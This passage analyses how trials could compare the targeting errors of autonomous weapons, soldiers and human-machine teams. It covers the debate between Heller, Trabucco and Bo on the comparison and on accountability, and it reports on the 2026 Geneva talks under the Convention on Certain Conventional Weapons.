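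A machine whose rules of engagement let it wait until someone shoots at it has more time, and so an easier task, than a soldier who has to fire first to survive. Ronald Arkin counts this ability to wait as an advantage of robots, but a person controlling an unarmoured robot from a safe distance could wait just as long. A trial should therefore compare the machine with remote operators as well as with soldiers on the spot. If remote operators made as few errors as the autonomous machine, the benefit would come from keeping people out of danger, not from the software.

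The soldiers in the trial should also be holding rifles. Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. Volunteers who pressed a key to "shoot" might make fewer of these mistakes than they would on patrol.

The trial needs many non-targets. If a machine fires on none of 300 civilians, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. Testers would need about 2,300 empty-handed civilians each for the humans and the machine to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 1 percent, by the usual statistical standard. About 30 people with long objects would be enough to tell an error rate of 8 percent from one of 40 percent. But a random sample from the town would have to include about 3,000 civilians to contain 30 such people, so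 testers would do better to add them deliberately and correct for their overrepresentation afterwards.

These have to be separate encounters. A video of one farmer may contain 2,300 frames, but it is still one farmer.

Counting errors also ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose each of the soldier's 21 errors in the town kills one person with a rifle, while each of the machine's 14 kills three with a small missile. The machine makes a third fewer errors but kills twice as many people. Testers should report the deaths that each kind of error, including missing a gunman, would probably cause, so that people who value those deaths differently can reach their own conclusions.

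Even a good trial could not reproduce mortal danger, so it would probably understate how many mistakes frightened soldiers make. An army could partly make up for this by running the software on video from real patrols without letting it fire. Analysts would then compare its labels with what the soldiers did, including the times they correctly held fire, which current records leave out. The analysts would still have to find out who the people in the video were, and might have to visit the village to do so.

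### The girl with the radio

Correctly identifying someone does not settle whether to shoot them. Paul Scharre's Rangers correctly judged that a girl herding goats was probably scouting for the Taliban, and by his account the law allowed them to kill her, but they did not shoot. A test that rewarded hits on lawful targets would count their decision as a false negative and score a machine that shot her as correct.

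Testers could avoid this by asking three questions about each person in the trial: what is she doing, does the law allow an attack on her, and should anyone attack her? The first is a question of fact, and the testers know the answer. Lawyers would have to answer the second before the trial, and cases on which they disagreed should not count as errors by either the humans or the machine. The third depends on what the army and its government want, which they would have to state beforehand too.

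Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the law of war and can have bad results as well as good. The Rangers' case supports him on the law, but many people would still think less of a weapon that shot the girl. A commander could set the weapon never to fire on an unarmed child, and that might work if it could recognise one. But somebody would have to think of that restriction before the mission, whereas the Rangers could decide when they saw her.

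### The soldier and the machine together

Most armies plan to use people and software together, so a trial should test the combination as well as each alone. The combination might do better than either, or no better than the machine. The table continues the invented example, in which the soldier and the machine have different error rates for empty hands and long objects.

| Who decides | Risk with empty hands | Risk with a long object | Errors per 1,000 in the town | Errors per 1,000 at harvest |
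|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 2% | 8% | 21 | 50 |
| Machine alone | 1% | 40% | 14 | 205 |
| Both must agree, unrelated errors | 0.02% | 3.2% | 0.5 | 16 |
| Both must agree, errors overlap as much as possible | 1% | 8% | 11 | 45 |
| Soldier approves whatever the machine proposes | 1% | 40% | 14 | 205 |

If the soldier's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the chance that both would fire on the boy is 8 percent of 40 percent, or 3.2 percent. If the soldier errs only on people whom the machine also gets wrong, the risk is 8 percent. If he approves everything, as some of Lavender's users nearly did, the risk returns to 40 percent.

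Testing the soldier and the machine separately cannot show which row applies. The soldier's 8 percent comes from judging the scene by himself, and he may do worse after seeing the word "rifle" on a screen. An army could require him to give his own answer before seeing the machine's, but this takes time, and an army in a hurry might drop the rule.

Requiring agreement also lets more gunmen escape. If the soldier and the machine each recognise 90 percent of them, and their misses are unrelated, they will agree on 81 percent. If either could fire without the other's agreement, the boy's risk would rise to about 45 percent. A squad that patrols beside an autonomous weapon could end up with this arrangement without anyone planning it.

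### Heller and Bo on the value of a comparison

Heller and Trabucco complain that critics examine the limits of machines closely but take human judgement for granted. In his own 2023 article, Heller says the critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions, and that no such person exists. This is a fair objection to scenarios like the one with the toy guns. He then predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers can. He and Trabucco are more careful in their joint article, where they say nobody can yet determine which would do better and call their own analysis impressionistic.

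Some of the evidence in that article is also weaker than it looks. Friendly fire caused 77 percent of American armoured vehicle losses in the 1991 Gulf War (27 of 35), but that share is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. Trabucco and Heller predict that machines will not have the bias that leads soldiers who expect to find the enemy to mistake civilians for fighters, but a classifier that had learned to associate rubble with rifles would have a similar bias.

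The legal researcher Marta Bo replied to Heller in 2025 with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, which argues that "humans against machines" is the wrong comparison. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, calls human-machine teaming its default approach. People choose and label the training data, and the software influences officers' decisions. If an officer approves a strike on a man whom Lavender has wrongly marked, it makes little sense to assign the error wholly to either the officer or Lavender.

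She also points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that states have not agreed what error rate, whether 50 percent or 70, would make a weapon unlawfully indiscriminate. Research on medical mistakes suggests that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people, so some may reject a machine even if it makes fewer errors than a soldier.

Most of these objections are reasons to improve the comparison rather than abandon it. Researchers can collect the missing human statistics and test human-machine teams. Testers can also rank a soldier, a machine and a team without knowing the legal limit, though the winner might still be too inaccurate to use. Bo's other objection is harder to answer. She says that obeying the law of war takes judgement about context and values, and that comparing scores treats a program's output as if it were such judgement. Testers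 can count wrong attacks whatever produced them, but a trial cannot show that a machine would judge well in situations the trial left out.

The results could have legal consequences because armies must take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with autonomous weapons would have to use them wherever they harmed fewer civilians. By the same reasoning, it would have to keep the hypothetical machine away from the harvest if soldiers would harm fewer civilians there.

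No comparison of error rates would measure whether autonomous weapons lead to more wars. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that they could make wars easier to start, because fewer soldiers would die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths could have the same effect, though he thinks the objection applies to most modern weapons. If a machine made half as many errors per encounter as soldiers do, but its owner fought three times as often, it would hit one and a half times as many civilians.

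### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Critics also object that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Heller replies, in Bo's summary, that the same is already true of soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if machines make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

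The human record partly supports him. No court convicted anyone of killing the people in Haditha, and the inspector who examined the Kabul strike found no violation of law. Bo accepts that the gap exists but refuses to treat it as inevitable. She argues that calling something a mistake can conceal failures throughout the system. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how each person involved in a strike can blame somebody else's information. Software adds programmers, data labellers and suppliers to the people involved. After Minab, officials complained about over-reliance on AI, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the data.

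Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target could similarly become a scapegoat for those who set the time limit.

Heller argues that a machine only does what people programmed it to do, so it does not decide to kill anyone. That makes it easier to name the people behind an attack, but criminal liability usually also depends on what they intended or knew. A programmer who used badly labelled pictures three years before the attack may know nothing about the boy. Bo expects courts to rely more on whether people could foresee the harm and whether supervisors failed to step in. As of 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such a system, so Bo's prediction is still a guess.

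A published trial would make harm easier to foresee. A commander who knew that a machine fired on 40 percent of people carrying long objects, and still sent it where people were harvesting crops, would struggle to argue that the deaths were accidental. The risk of blame also gives armies a reason to avoid testing or keep the results secret, unless the law holds them responsible for what they could have found out.

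The draft before the Geneva talks in March 2026 recognized that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed this. The principle does not settle which person should be held responsible.

### What the Geneva talks agreed in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of government experts adopted a set of "elements" that might be part of a future agreement on autonomous weapons. Reuters reporter Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, had earlier described the planned text as non-binding.

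The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result the following week. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It also lists ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He had apparently softened this last requirement the day before the text was adopted. In another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the text requires only that understanding be possible.

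The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises the July draft for requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC mentions no maximum error rate or comparison with soldiers, so a state could apparently decide for itself what counted as adequate. In March, Stop Killer Robots had urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations", which include only the unexpected situations that their programmers thought of.

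The July wording may not match what the group adopted. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The summary by In den Bosch does not explicitly mention testing.

The text also refers to legal reviews, in which a state checks whether the law allows it to use a new weapon, not whether each target is correct. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that it understood the text to mean that each state would conduct these reviews under its own existing obligations. It also said that the words on control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. On these readings, a state could let a weapon attack the boy without anyone looking at him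 first, if people had exercised their judgement earlier.

The definition of an autonomous weapon matters too. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from the previous December, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In den Bosch said in September that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would probably count even if its owners never used that mode. Lavender probably would not, because it had no weapon attached.

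The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would outlaw the weapon in the bat scenario, however accurate it was. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, unlike a bus that carries troops in the morning and may be full of civilians by the afternoon. Trabucco and Heller support a similar limit where machines cannot distinguish lawful targets from civilians, and say it would "essentially guarantee" compliance with the rule of distinction. That claim is too strong, because a classifier can still mistake a bus for a tank.

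In November, the treaty's members met for five days to decide what to do next. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that they had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

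The experts already have some material for a common test. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists four workshops that UNIDIR planned for the September session. They use realistic scenarios of autonomous weapons in combat, with legal questions for delegates to discuss. To measure errors, somebody would have to turn the scenarios into scenes that soldiers, machines and teams could all judge.
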